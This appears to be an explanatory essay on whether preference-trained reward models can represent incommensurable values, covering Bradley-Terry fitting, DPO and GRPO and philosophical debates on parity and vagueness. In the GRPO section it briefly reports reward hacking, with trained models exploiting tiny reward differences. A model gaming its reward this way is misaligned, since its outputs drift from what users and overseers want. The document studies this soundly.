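# Can preference-trained reward models represent values that resist complete ranking?

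## What is a reward model, and what is a complete ranking?

A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It then gives any answer a single number, which is higher for the kind of answer people tend to choose. Developers use this number to train chatbots. Some of these choices are hard. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a scan has found pancreatic cancer that has spread to the liver, and asks what happens now. One answer states in its second sentence that most people with this diagnosis live less than a year, then explains what each treatment can and cannot do. The other opens with sympathy, explains what the next appointments are for, and offers to go through the survival figures whenever the person wants them. An annotator, someone paid to compare answers, has to pick the better one.

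The annotator may think the blunt answer is better for someone with affairs to settle and the gentle one is better for someone who read the scan report an hour ago, and may conclude that neither is better overall. That does not necessarily make them equally good. Many philosophers hold that for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equal. Two numbers cannot be related this way, because either one is higher or they are the same. Can a model that gives every answer a single number represent such a pair, or does it have to rate one answer slightly higher or both the same?

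### From a choice to a trained chatbot

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already hold a conversation. Developers collect prompts and generate two answers to each. They prefer to generate them with the model being trained, or a closely related one, because models write differently, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. A person then reads both answers and marks the better one. This judgment is only relative, since both answers may be wrong. Much of the method's appeal is that comparing answers is easier than writing them. For example, people can often tell which of two poems is better even if they cannot write a good one.

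A reward model is usually a language model altered to take in a prompt and an answer and output one number instead of text. Training adjusts it until the chosen answer in each pair tends to score above the rejected one. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, uses only the gap between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model. The team ran one reward model over several public collections of human choices. Chosen answers averaged about −4 in a collection called HH-RLHF, while rejected answers averaged about 12 in one from the Arena website, where visitors compare chatbots. The team warn against ranking the collections by these figures.

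In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. Amazon's team trained on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but didn't use the human choices that came with them. Every score came from a reward model that anyone can download. In this way, an annotator's judgement about two answers can shape replies to questions the annotator never saw.

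### Where preference training stands in 2026

In 2022 and 2023, the standard post-training recipe was to train a model to imitate good answers, then train a reward model, then apply reinforcement learning. By 2026, developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one, according to Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026). Preference training is now one stage among several. Amazon's recipe has eight stages, the last of which is RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also ran RLHF as the last of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the ways crowd workers help improve the company's models.

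Three other sources of training signal now stand beside human choices:

- *Verifiable rewards.* A program checks whether the mathematical answer matches or whether the code passes its tests. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make a task checkable if they possibly can, and concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly resists this.
- *Rubrics.* An AI judge marks an answer against a list of explicit criteria. The marks then go into one combined score, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, so a rubric can also end in a single number. Reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).
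- *AI feedback.* A language model takes the annotator's place and does the choosing. Cost is one reason: Lambert puts a smaller contract for human choices at around $500,000. Outsiders do not know how the leading developers divide the work between people and machines.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation as a major family of methods. These methods train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, though a reward remains implicit in the mathematics.

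Developers now largely use checkers to train models on tasks with checkable answers, and preference training for the rest. Amazon's team found that their reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer had met a complex set of instructions, so they kept such prompts out of the final stage. That stage improved creative writing most, raising the model's win rate on a standard test from 38.6% to 53.0%. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. Pairs of answers that are hard to rank seem most likely to come up in the same kinds of tasks, since it is easy to rank a correct proof above an incorrect one.

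### Four verdicts on a pair

An annotator free to give any verdict on two answers might give one of four: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or none of these is true. If none is true, the answers are *incommensurable*. This is the stricter of the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Some authors use the word more loosely, for pairs that people can rank without being able to say how much better one is. Those pairs pose no difficulty for a ranking. For example, oatmeal may be plainly a better breakfast than cereal, but not by any definite amount.

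The screens on which annotators work have room for fewer verdicts.

| The annotator's verdict | Recorded if a choice is compulsory | Recorded if there is a tie button |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | First | First |
| Second is better | Second | Second |
| Equally good | First or second | Tie |
| None of these | First or second | Tie, first or second |

Both designs are in use. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. Arena and the common five-point scale both offer a tie. But a tie option does not add the fourth verdict. Lambert describes a tie as "about the same", and an annotator who finds the blunt and the gentle answer very different, with neither better, means something else. That annotator can choose the tie anyway or pick a side, and the record will be misleading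 in either case.

Most of the detail in the labels is lost before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces them to a chosen and a rejected answer. "Slightly better" and "far better" become the same label, and a tie does not fit the format because it has no chosen answer.

### What it is that cannot be ranked

Incommensurability, in this sense, is a relation between options, such as the two answers on the screen, two careers or two treatments. These are easy to confuse with abstract values such as honesty and kindness, which the answers display to different degrees. Honesty and kindness may have no common unit, but many answers that differ in both are still easy to rank. If the blunt answer had given a survival figure that was ten years out of date, and the gentle one had been accurate throughout, few annotators would have hesitated to choose the gentle one.

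A comparison also has to be made in some respect. The blunt answer may be clearly better at informing and clearly worse at comforting, and the two answers may be incommensurable only when judged overall as replies to this person. Annotators get some help from their instructions. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Instructions can settle some hard pairs by giving one consideration priority. If they only list the considerations, the annotator has to weigh them.

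*Incomparable* is a stronger term than incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines two options as incomparable if no positive value relation holds between them, so that we can only say what their relation is not. If better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations, the two terms apply to the same pairs. The philosopher Ruth Chang has proposed a fourth, being "on a par", and if this relation exists, some incommensurable options are comparable. But the philosopher Joseph Raz treated the two words as synonyms, and some machine learning papers use "incomparable" for everything that is incommensurable in the sense above.

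### Complete and transitive rankings

Two properties, completeness and transitivity, determine whether a ranking can place more than two options in a single line from best to worst. Suppose we add a third reply to the cancer patient, a dismissive one that only recommends seeing a doctor. A ranking of the three is *complete* if every pair gets one of the first three verdicts, meaning that one reply is better or the two are exactly equally good. It is *transitive* if, whenever one reply is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

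A ranking can be transitive or complete without being both. If the blunt and gentle answers both beat the brush-off, but neither beats or equals the other, the ranking is transitive but incomplete. If blunt beats gentle, gentle beats the brush-off, and the brush-off beats blunt, the ranking is complete because every pair has a winner, but it forms a cycle, so it isn't transitive and no answer ranks highest. The remedies also differ, because a missing comparison might call for another kind of label, while a cycle means that no single order can fit all the labels already collected.

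A *complete ranking* has both properties, completeness and transitivity, and allows ties. Mathematicians call it a total preorder. Three answers form three pairs, and four possible verdicts on each pair give 64 possible sets of comparisons. Of these, 27 are complete and 29 are transitive, but only 13 are both: six strict orders, six with one tie, and one in which all three answers are equal. Scoring the three answers with any numbers always produces one of these 13.

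Developers seldom state the condition, but they accept it when they decide to use a score. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF back through economics and control theory and lists the assumptions it picked up along the way, including that all preferences can be quantified and measured.

### Why annotators split evenly

Suppose a developer shows a hundred annotators the blunt answer and the gentle answer, and fifty choose each. At least four situations could produce this split.

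The answers might be equally good. This is most plausible when they hardly differ, as with two versions of the gentle answer that list the same appointments in a different order. People then pick more or less at random, and it doesn't matter which answer the chatbot learns to give.

Two very different replies might be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. In that case, each annotator who judges them this way must choose one anyway, because the interface requires a choice. Neither more facts about the case nor more annotators would show that one is better.

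The annotators might instead be uncertain. One answer is better, but they cannot tell which, perhaps because they do not know whether the survival figure is current or how much this patient wants to hear. More information would help, and a chatbot might get it if it could ask the patient a question. Philosophers distinguish this kind of ignorance from vagueness, where "better" has no sharp boundary and there may be no fact about which answer is better.

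Finally, the annotators might disagree. Fifty might be sure that a patient deserves the truth at once, while another fifty are just as sure that it can wait. None of them finds the comparison hard, and each may have a complete ranking of every answer. Only the group is evenly split, which raises the question of whose judgement should count. That question does not come up when a single person is torn.

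Fitting a reward model to a fifty-fifty count pushes the two scores together in all four situations. These situations will also be mixed among real annotators. Some of the hundred will be sure of their choice, others will be guessing, and a few will think the question has no answer, but their clicks look the same in the data. If only one annotator sees each pair, the data show no split, just one chosen answer and one rejected answer, as they would if the choice had been easy.

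## Does training on pairwise comparisons assume that everything can be ranked?

Yes, because any training method that gives each answer a single number ranks all the answers, whatever it assumes about how people choose. The usual formula makes further assumptions, some of them doubtful, but replacing it with a more realistic one would still produce a complete ranking.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

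Let r(A) be the score that a reward model gives answer A. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two answers to the same prompt into the probability that an annotator chooses the first:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1.1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 75%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Because only the lead matters, choices cannot show which of two reward functions is right if, for each prompt, they differ by the same amount on every response, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

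Training goes the other way, from choices to scores. Each comparison adds a loss of

−log P(chosen over rejected)

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is 0.29 if the chosen answer leads by 1.1, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.39 if the chosen answer trails by 1.1. In the code that Lambert prints, the model reads each answer separately, together with the prompt. The two answers meet only when the program subtracts one score from the other.

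When people split evenly between two options, the loss is lowest when the options' scores are equal. Some researchers also let people say they have no preference. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, code this answer as half a vote for each option, so the loss is again lowest when the scores are equal.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard derivation of this curve, which comes from the study of consumer and travel choices. A person perceives the reward of each option plus a random error, and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the curve exactly. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025)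 offers another reading, in which each annotator is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, and the randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair.

On both readings, people split evenly because the answers are close in value. The formula cannot represent the blunt answer and the gentle one as hard to compare because they are good in such different ways.

### One number per answer is enough

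If a rule r gives each answer to a prompt a real number, and A counts as at least as good as B when r(A) ≥ r(B), then r yields a complete ranking of the answers.

- *Complete.* Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So for any two answers, either one ranks higher or they tie.
- *Transitive.* If r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(B) ≥ r(C), then r(A) ≥ r(C).

The result would hold even for random scores, so it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss or the annotators.

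Conversely, single scores can represent any complete ranking of finitely many answers, and there are finitely many answers below any fixed length. Each answer's score is the number of answers it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as every answer that B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower. If A is strictly better, A's count includes A and B's does not, so A's score is higher. Single scores can therefore represent every complete ranking of these answers but no other kind of preference.

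Direct preference optimisation does not escape this, although it has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to raise the reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. A constant β sets how strongly training holds the model back. They show that the model that best meets this goal satisfies

r(A) = β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) + a constant for the prompt

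where π(A) is the probability that the trained model gives answer A, and π_ref(A) is the same probability for the reference model. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so they can put the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model directly. That term is the implicit reward. It is one real number for each answer, so the proof applies. A model trained this way ranks every answer it could write by how much more or less likely training has made it.

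### What each assumption contributes

Three assumptions usually arrive together, and critics of Bradley-Terry do not always say which one they are rejecting.

| Assumption | Does the complete ranking depend on it? | Do the predicted percentages depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer has one number | Yes, and nothing else is needed | Yes |
| The odds of a choice depend only on the gap between the numbers | No | Yes |
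| All annotators share one reward | No, but without it each annotator may have a different ranking | Yes, when developers pool the labels |

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need Bradley-Terry. A reward model is used to pick out good answers, so its scores only need to put answers in the right order, not predict what share of annotators would agree. They propose training an ordinary classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, looking at one answer at a time, and using its output as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, using each learned score to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better, although Bradley-Terry came out ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

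This is good evidence that the second assumption is unnecessary, but the classifier still relies on the first. It also gives each answer one number, and "the right order" means the order set by a true reward that every answer is assumed to have. The annotators in these experiments were reward models with noise added to their choices, so they already had a complete ranking. The experiments therefore show how well each method recovers such a ranking from noisy labels, but not what either method would do if no such ranking existed.

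Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a different argument against the second assumption. Bradley-Terry infers how much better an answer is from how often people choose it. But nearly everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements the same large gap. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to swap the worse answer for the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The amounts clustered more tightly than Bradley-Terry implies, with fewer extreme values. A model trained on them predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone.

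Money gives a better measure of the size of an improvement, but it does not help with incommensurable answers. The amounts still go into a single score, and Whitfill and Slocum assume complete preferences in their proofs. An annotator who finds the blunt and gentle answers incommensurable has no obvious figure to enter, since even zero would mean that they are equally good.

The third assumption is that all annotators share one ranking. Suppose half the annotators put the blunt answer 2 points ahead of the gentle one, and the other half do the reverse. A model fitted to all the labels gives both answers the same score and predicts a 50% split. That prediction is right for the group as a whole but wrong for each annotator, who would choose their favourite 88% of the time. Fitting a separate reward for each annotator would remove this assumption, but it would produce many complete rankings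 instead of one.

When people's choices do not match the assumed model, researchers can also try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with short driving tasks in which participants compared pairs of routes. Training participants to judge routes by a chosen rule brought their choices close to the model built on that rule, and in some settings just rewording the question helped. But a second group, trained in one task and tested in another, did not carry the rule over. This approach makes labels easier to fit, but if someone found two options incommensurable before the training, a rule for choosing between them would hide that.

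### The completeness axiom

The assumption that every pair can be ranked is older than machine learning. Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of weighing up everything in life from Jeremy Bentham to Frank Ramsey, who gave it its first quantitative form in 1931. The best-known version is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that if someone's preferences obey a short list of axioms, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. One of the axioms, completeness, is the assumption that every pair can be ranked, with ties allowed.

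Von Neumann and Morgenstern had reservations about the completeness axiom, and granted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two options nor call them equal. The mathematician Robert Aumann went further in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought completeness was the most questionable of the axioms because, besides describing real people inaccurately as the others do, it was hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. He showed that a utility function still exists without it, and assigns A a higher number than B whenever the person prefers A to B. But a higher number for A doesn't always mean that the person prefers A, since they may have no ranking of the two.

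Textbook accounts of RLHF mostly use the older version. Zeng and colleagues state that preferences are assumed to be complete and transitive, then introduce the reward function to model them. Their definition of completeness is stricter than von Neumann and Morgenstern's because, as written, it requires one option to be preferred and does not allow ties.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to this practice. They use the term "preferential gaps" for pairs in which a person neither prefers one option nor likes both equally. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They conclude that a utility function can only approximate human preferences. They explain that developers still use reward functions because they take up much less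 space than a long list of separate comparisons and give more guidance about new cases, since they can score answers nobody has seen before.

Aumann's result suggests a modest standard for reward models. A model that gives each option a single score perhaps cannot show which pairs have no ranking, but it could at least score the preferred option higher wherever there is a genuine preference.

### A slightly better answer

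Philosophers use the *small-improvement test* to argue that some options are incommensurable. Here it tests how a model that gives each answer a single score handles a pair that may have no ranking. Call the blunt answer A and the gentle answer B. Let A+ be the blunt answer with one useful addition, the phone number of a specialist nurse. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. So if A+ is not better than B, A and B are not equally good.

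Suppose 100 annotators compare each pair, with these results:

- A against B: 50 choose each.
- A+ against A: 75 choose A+.
- A+ against B: 50 choose each.

Adding a phone number improves the blunt answer, but not enough to settle the choice between blunt and gentle. This makes sense if people find the choice hard for reasons the phone number doesn't address.

A Bradley-Terry model can fit the first two results perfectly. The even split requires r(A) = r(B), and the 75% requires r(A+) to be 1.1 higher than r(A). But then r(A+) is also 1.1 higher than r(B), so the model must predict that 75% will choose A+ over B, when the true figure is 50%.

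The best fit to all three results, weighted equally, is a compromise, with scores of about 0.34 for A+, 0 for B and −0.34 for A.

| Pair | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 75% | 67% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 58% |
| B over A | 50% | 58% |

The fit produces a strict ranking, with A+ first, B second and A last, even though no group of annotators favoured B over A, or A+ over B. When every pair has been compared equally often, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. A+ won 125 of its 200 comparisons, B won 100 and A won 75, so B ranks second.

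A developer would probably not notice, because the average loss is 0.665 and no model could get below 0.650 on these results. With 100 annotators per pair, chance alone often moves an even split by five points or more, so a prediction of 58% would not look badly wrong.

Most real data could not show this problem, because testing for it requires three answers that have each been compared with the other two. Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, and Sun and colleagues add that a given answer usually appears in only one comparison. Without those three-way comparisons, the model can fit every label and still be wrong about A+ and B, and the error can't be detected from the data.

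Replacing the Gumbel errors with normal ones gives an older formula, due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which has the same problem. If an even split always means equal scores, A and B must have the same score, so A+ must do equally well against both. A curve with a flat stretch avoids this. On the flat stretch, people choose at random until the gap between scores passes some threshold. With a threshold of 1, scores of 1.2 for A+, 0.6 for B and 0 for A could reproduce all three results exactly. But these scores still put B above A, a ranking that comes from the model rather than from people's preferences.

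All these fits keep A+ above A, which is the one clear preference in the data, so they meet Aumann's modest standard. Bradley-Terry does not always do this. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators choose A+ over A, 90 choose A over the dismissive reply that only recommends a doctor, and 60 choose A+ over that reply. Most annotators prefer A+ to each of the other replies, but the fitted model scores A higher because A has 135 total wins and A+ has 115.

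### When a near-tie does harm

The obvious defence is that this matters little. If neither the blunt nor the gentle answer is better, a patient who receives either has no complaint, and a reward model that scores them almost equally is accurate enough. An invented lead of 0.34 is a small error, and it favours an answer that is not worse than the other.

How much this matters depends on how strongly training amplifies small gaps. Under the objective Rafailov and colleagues start from, the trained model's odds of giving B instead of A equal the old odds times exp(gap/β). With a gap of 0.34 and β at 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4, and the defence looks sound. With β at 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 30, so a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would then give B 97% of the time, even though the annotators were evenly divided.

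Other methods ignore the size of the gap between scores. In best-of-N sampling, as Lambert describes it, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 10.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most common reinforcement learning method, can have a similar effect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes group-relative methods of this kind as the default for language models. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to how far it scored above or below the group's average. The original version also divides this distance by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so four answers that score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get exactly the same treatment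 as four that score 0, 1, 2 and 3. With only two answers, as Gao and colleagues note, the division preserves only which one scored higher.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this result in language models trained on multi-step tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, the only differences left are tiny ones in a supplementary reward, and the division scales them up to full size. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found the same thing in image generators. Their reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and training optimized for the small differences that remained. Scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark under one reward model and garishly saturated under another.

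The available remedies suit some near-ties better than others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, so a small gap in scores produces only a small update. Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This made their training more stable, and it makes sense when one image is slightly better and a direct comparison can reveal which. It could make things worse for incommensurable answers, because the second model must still pick a winner, and in a group of two the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.

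Small pushes can also add up. If the reward model scores the blunt answer slightly higher on some prompts and the gentle answer on others, more or less at random, the pushes should largely cancel out. The defence fails when the reward model consistently favours the same kind of answer, as it did with the dark images. A slight but steady preference for gentle answers, repeated over thousands of prompts, could produce a chatbot that almost never gives the blunt one, even to a patient who has little time to settle their affairs.

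## Are there options that cannot be ranked?

Many philosophers, especially ethicists, think that some options cannot be ranked. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) acknowledge that this view is common, although they argue against it in *The case for comparability*. The usual evidence is a short argument about two careers, which seems to show that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this result, and their explanations require different kinds of model.

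### The lawyer and the clarinettist

In 1986, Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose that neither career would be better, and then raise the lawyer's salary a little. The *small-improvement argument* has three premises:

1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with the raise is better than the legal career without it.
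3. The legal career with the raise is not better than the musical career.

The original careers are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one, so the raise would put law ahead. This step assumes transitivity, so the argument challenges only completeness. The phone number added to the blunt answer in the last section was the same kind of small improvement as the raise.

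The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several forerunners of Raz's argument. Leonard Savage hinted at a version about preferences in 1954. R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed another in 1974. Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also used the argument in the 1980s.

The second premise is hard to deny. The other two are judgments about a particular pair of careers, and such judgments can be wrong. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) gives a version of the argument that doesn't need them. Imagine a long row of legal careers, each paying a dollar more than the last. The musical career is better than the one at the bottom and worse than the one at the top. It is hard to believe that a single dollar could take a legal career from worse than the musical one to better. If it can't, some legal career in the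 row is neither better nor worse than the musical one. The two can't be equally good either, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

This version assumes, without relying on a judgment about any particular pair, that one dollar is never enough. That sounds uncomfortably like the claim that one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not.

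Dorr and colleagues raise a different worry, suggesting that "equally good" often has a coarse meaning that covers anything close. For example, the head of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs. A critic could object that one more term of teaching would then have put either candidate ahead, but the objection seems pedantic. When someone mentions a small raise, we switch to a finer standard, and the three premises are not all true on any single standard. This explanation works well for the CVs but less well for the careers, because someone who uses the fine standard throughout may still be unable to say that the raise settles the choice.

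### Why plural values are not enough

An older argument comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that there are many basic values, such as liberty and equality, which conflict and cannot all be measured on a common scale. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies this to AI and concludes that, if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

This inference has a gap. A utility function ranks options, and people can often rank options that serve quite different values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the extreme example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The two options serve different values, but no one would find the choice hard.

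Values with no common unit can still produce a complete ranking. The philosopher James Griffin says one value "trumps" another if any amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. Suppose accuracy trumped kindness in replies to patients, and we could rank replies by each. We would then rank all replies by accuracy and use kindness only to break ties. No amount of kindness would make up for a loss of accuracy, but we could still rank every pair of replies, and a reward model could represent the ranking by giving each reply a single score.

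In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz start from the principle that one option is better overall than another if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. This principle doesn't rank two options when each is better on some dimension, as with the blunt and gentle answers. Someone who believes in many values can add weights or priorities to rank these pairs. Incommensurability follows only if they hold instead that nothing settles how some of the pairs rank.

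A feeling of loss doesn't prove incommensurability either. Griffin points out that someone who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Incommensurability also doesn't require many values. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and Chang observes that this might make some of them impossible to rank even if pleasure were the only value. Having many values makes incommensurability more plausible, but the evidence has to come from particular pairs of options.

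### Perhaps we just don't know

The simplest explanation is that one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and we cannot tell which. Donald Regan has defended complete comparability along these lines. Careers in law and music differ in so many ways that they are very hard to compare, so it may seem that neither is better when we are only entitled to say that we are unsure. The first premise would then have no support. This view also leaves the standard theory of rational choice unchanged.

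Chang replies with an example in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. The question is only which drink tastes better to you, and you have tasted both. When Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee might fade before you tasted the tea, Chang changed the example to two dresses hanging side by side.

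The coffee and tea example makes it doubtful that ignorance explains every hard case. It is less relevant to careers or medical conversations, because an annotator's taste does not determine which answer is better for a patient. Chang's second example is closer to these cases. A hiring committee reads everything that two philosophers have written, consults experts around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who thinks it mistaken must explain why careful people make the same mistake so often. But a fairly simple explanation is that the committee would probably reach the same conclusion even if one candidate were very slightly better.

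More facts might not help anyway. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would still be hard if the student could foresee exactly how much each course would achieve. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that the student would still not know how much each achievement is worth. But if he could never learn this from any forecast, experience or argument, it is hard to see why we should think there is anything to know.

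### Does the word "better" guarantee a ranking?

Dorr and colleagues argue that completeness follows from the logic of comparative words: if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, one is at least as good as the other. They compare completeness to transitivity, which also seems to belong to the logic of comparison. If we hear that John is "glofer" than Mary, and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

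One of their arguments uses an everyday inference: "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better." This sounds valid, but it would fail if the papers were incommensurable, because Taylor's would not be as good as Kyle's and Kyle's would still not be better.

Another argument relies on Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose Raz was right about the careers. Then for any musical career, there is a legal career that is incommensurable both with it and with the same musical career at $10 more a year. We can therefore step from the first musical career to the legal one, and then to the better-paid musical one. Repeating this takes us from terrible careers to excellent ones, with each career incommensurable with the next. But if a good career is always better than one that isn't good, two incommensurable careers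 must either both be good or both not be good. So either every career in the chain is good or none is, which is absurd.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. One possible response is to reject the principle, as Johan Gustafsson has done. A musical career that only just counts as good then need not be better than a legal career that only just fails to. This is plausible when both careers are borderline, but it means denying that "a good career is better than one that isn't good", which sounds like a truism.

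Even if Dorr and colleagues are right that one of the two answers is at least as good as the other, their result is less useful to a developer than it might seem, because they don't hold that there is always a definite fact about which. They think hard cases are borderline cases of "better", and that people who say neither option is better usually mean that neither is *definitely* better.

### Is "better" vague, like "bald"?

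"Better" might be vague in the way "bald" is. Some people are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others there is no definite answer. On this view, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one, whereas Raz would call it false.

John Broome argued that all hard cases must be of this kind. Take the row of legal careers again, with the musical career fixed. Some legal careers in the middle are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the musical career. Suppose that for some of these, it is false that either career is better. Because "better" is vague, there should then be slightly better legal careers that are borderline cases: it is false that the musical career is better, but neither true nor false that the legal career is.

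Broome then applies what he calls the *collapsing principle*. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. By this principle, each borderline legal career is better than the musical one, so it was not borderline after all. Broome concludes that a vague comparative cannot also allow plain incommensurability. Since "better" is vague, every career in the zone must be a borderline case.

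The principle is meant to hold for all comparatives. Dorr and colleagues, who agree with Broome about vagueness, give a counterexample about weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and halfway through, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue.

- The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier.
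- The statue is definitely not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not false that these are heavier than the statue. By the principle, they are heavier.

The statue's weight would then have to fall between its weight without the crown and its weight with it, as if only part of the crown belonged to the statue, which is clearly wrong. Other philosophers have found more counterexamples and proposed repairs, but none has won general agreement. Without the principle, hard cases could be incommensurable in the middle of the zone and vague at its edges. Raz accepted that both incommensurability and vagueness occur.

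The vagueness view still has simplicity in its favour. Everyone already accepts that "better" is sometimes vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we need no further explanation.

Chang objects that we do not treat hard comparisons like borderline cases. Suppose Jack and Jill must each classify a borderline case of baldness as bald or not bald. They could flip a coin, and if their answers differed, they would not really disagree. But flipping a coin would be inappropriate for deciding whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, because they could give reasons and argue. Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is vague too, since no single small raise seems to turn a career that isn't good into one that is. Yet people can argue about whether a career is good just as seriously as about which of two is better. This seems right, and it suggests that Chang's test separates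 questions of value from questions like whether someone is bald, rather than incommensurability from vagueness.

### Rough equality

Parfit imagined a literary prize contested by two poets and a novelist. Suppose the Novelist is neither better nor worse than the First Poet, and the Second Poet is a little better than the First. It doesn't follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. Parfit and Griffin would call the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal", meaning that a comparison between such different writers can never be exact. The difference between them may still be large, and it may matter who wins. In later work, Parfit made the same point about two painful ordeals, one longer and one more intense, which can't be compared exactly because there is no precise scale for weighing length against intensity.

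The idea of rough equality is attractive because it is close to what people say about hard cases, that the options are "about as good as each other". It also explains why slightly improving one option may not make it better than the other. Unlike exact equality, rough equality is not transitive. The First Poet is roughly equal to the Novelist, and the Novelist is roughly equal to the Second Poet, but the Second Poet is better than the First.

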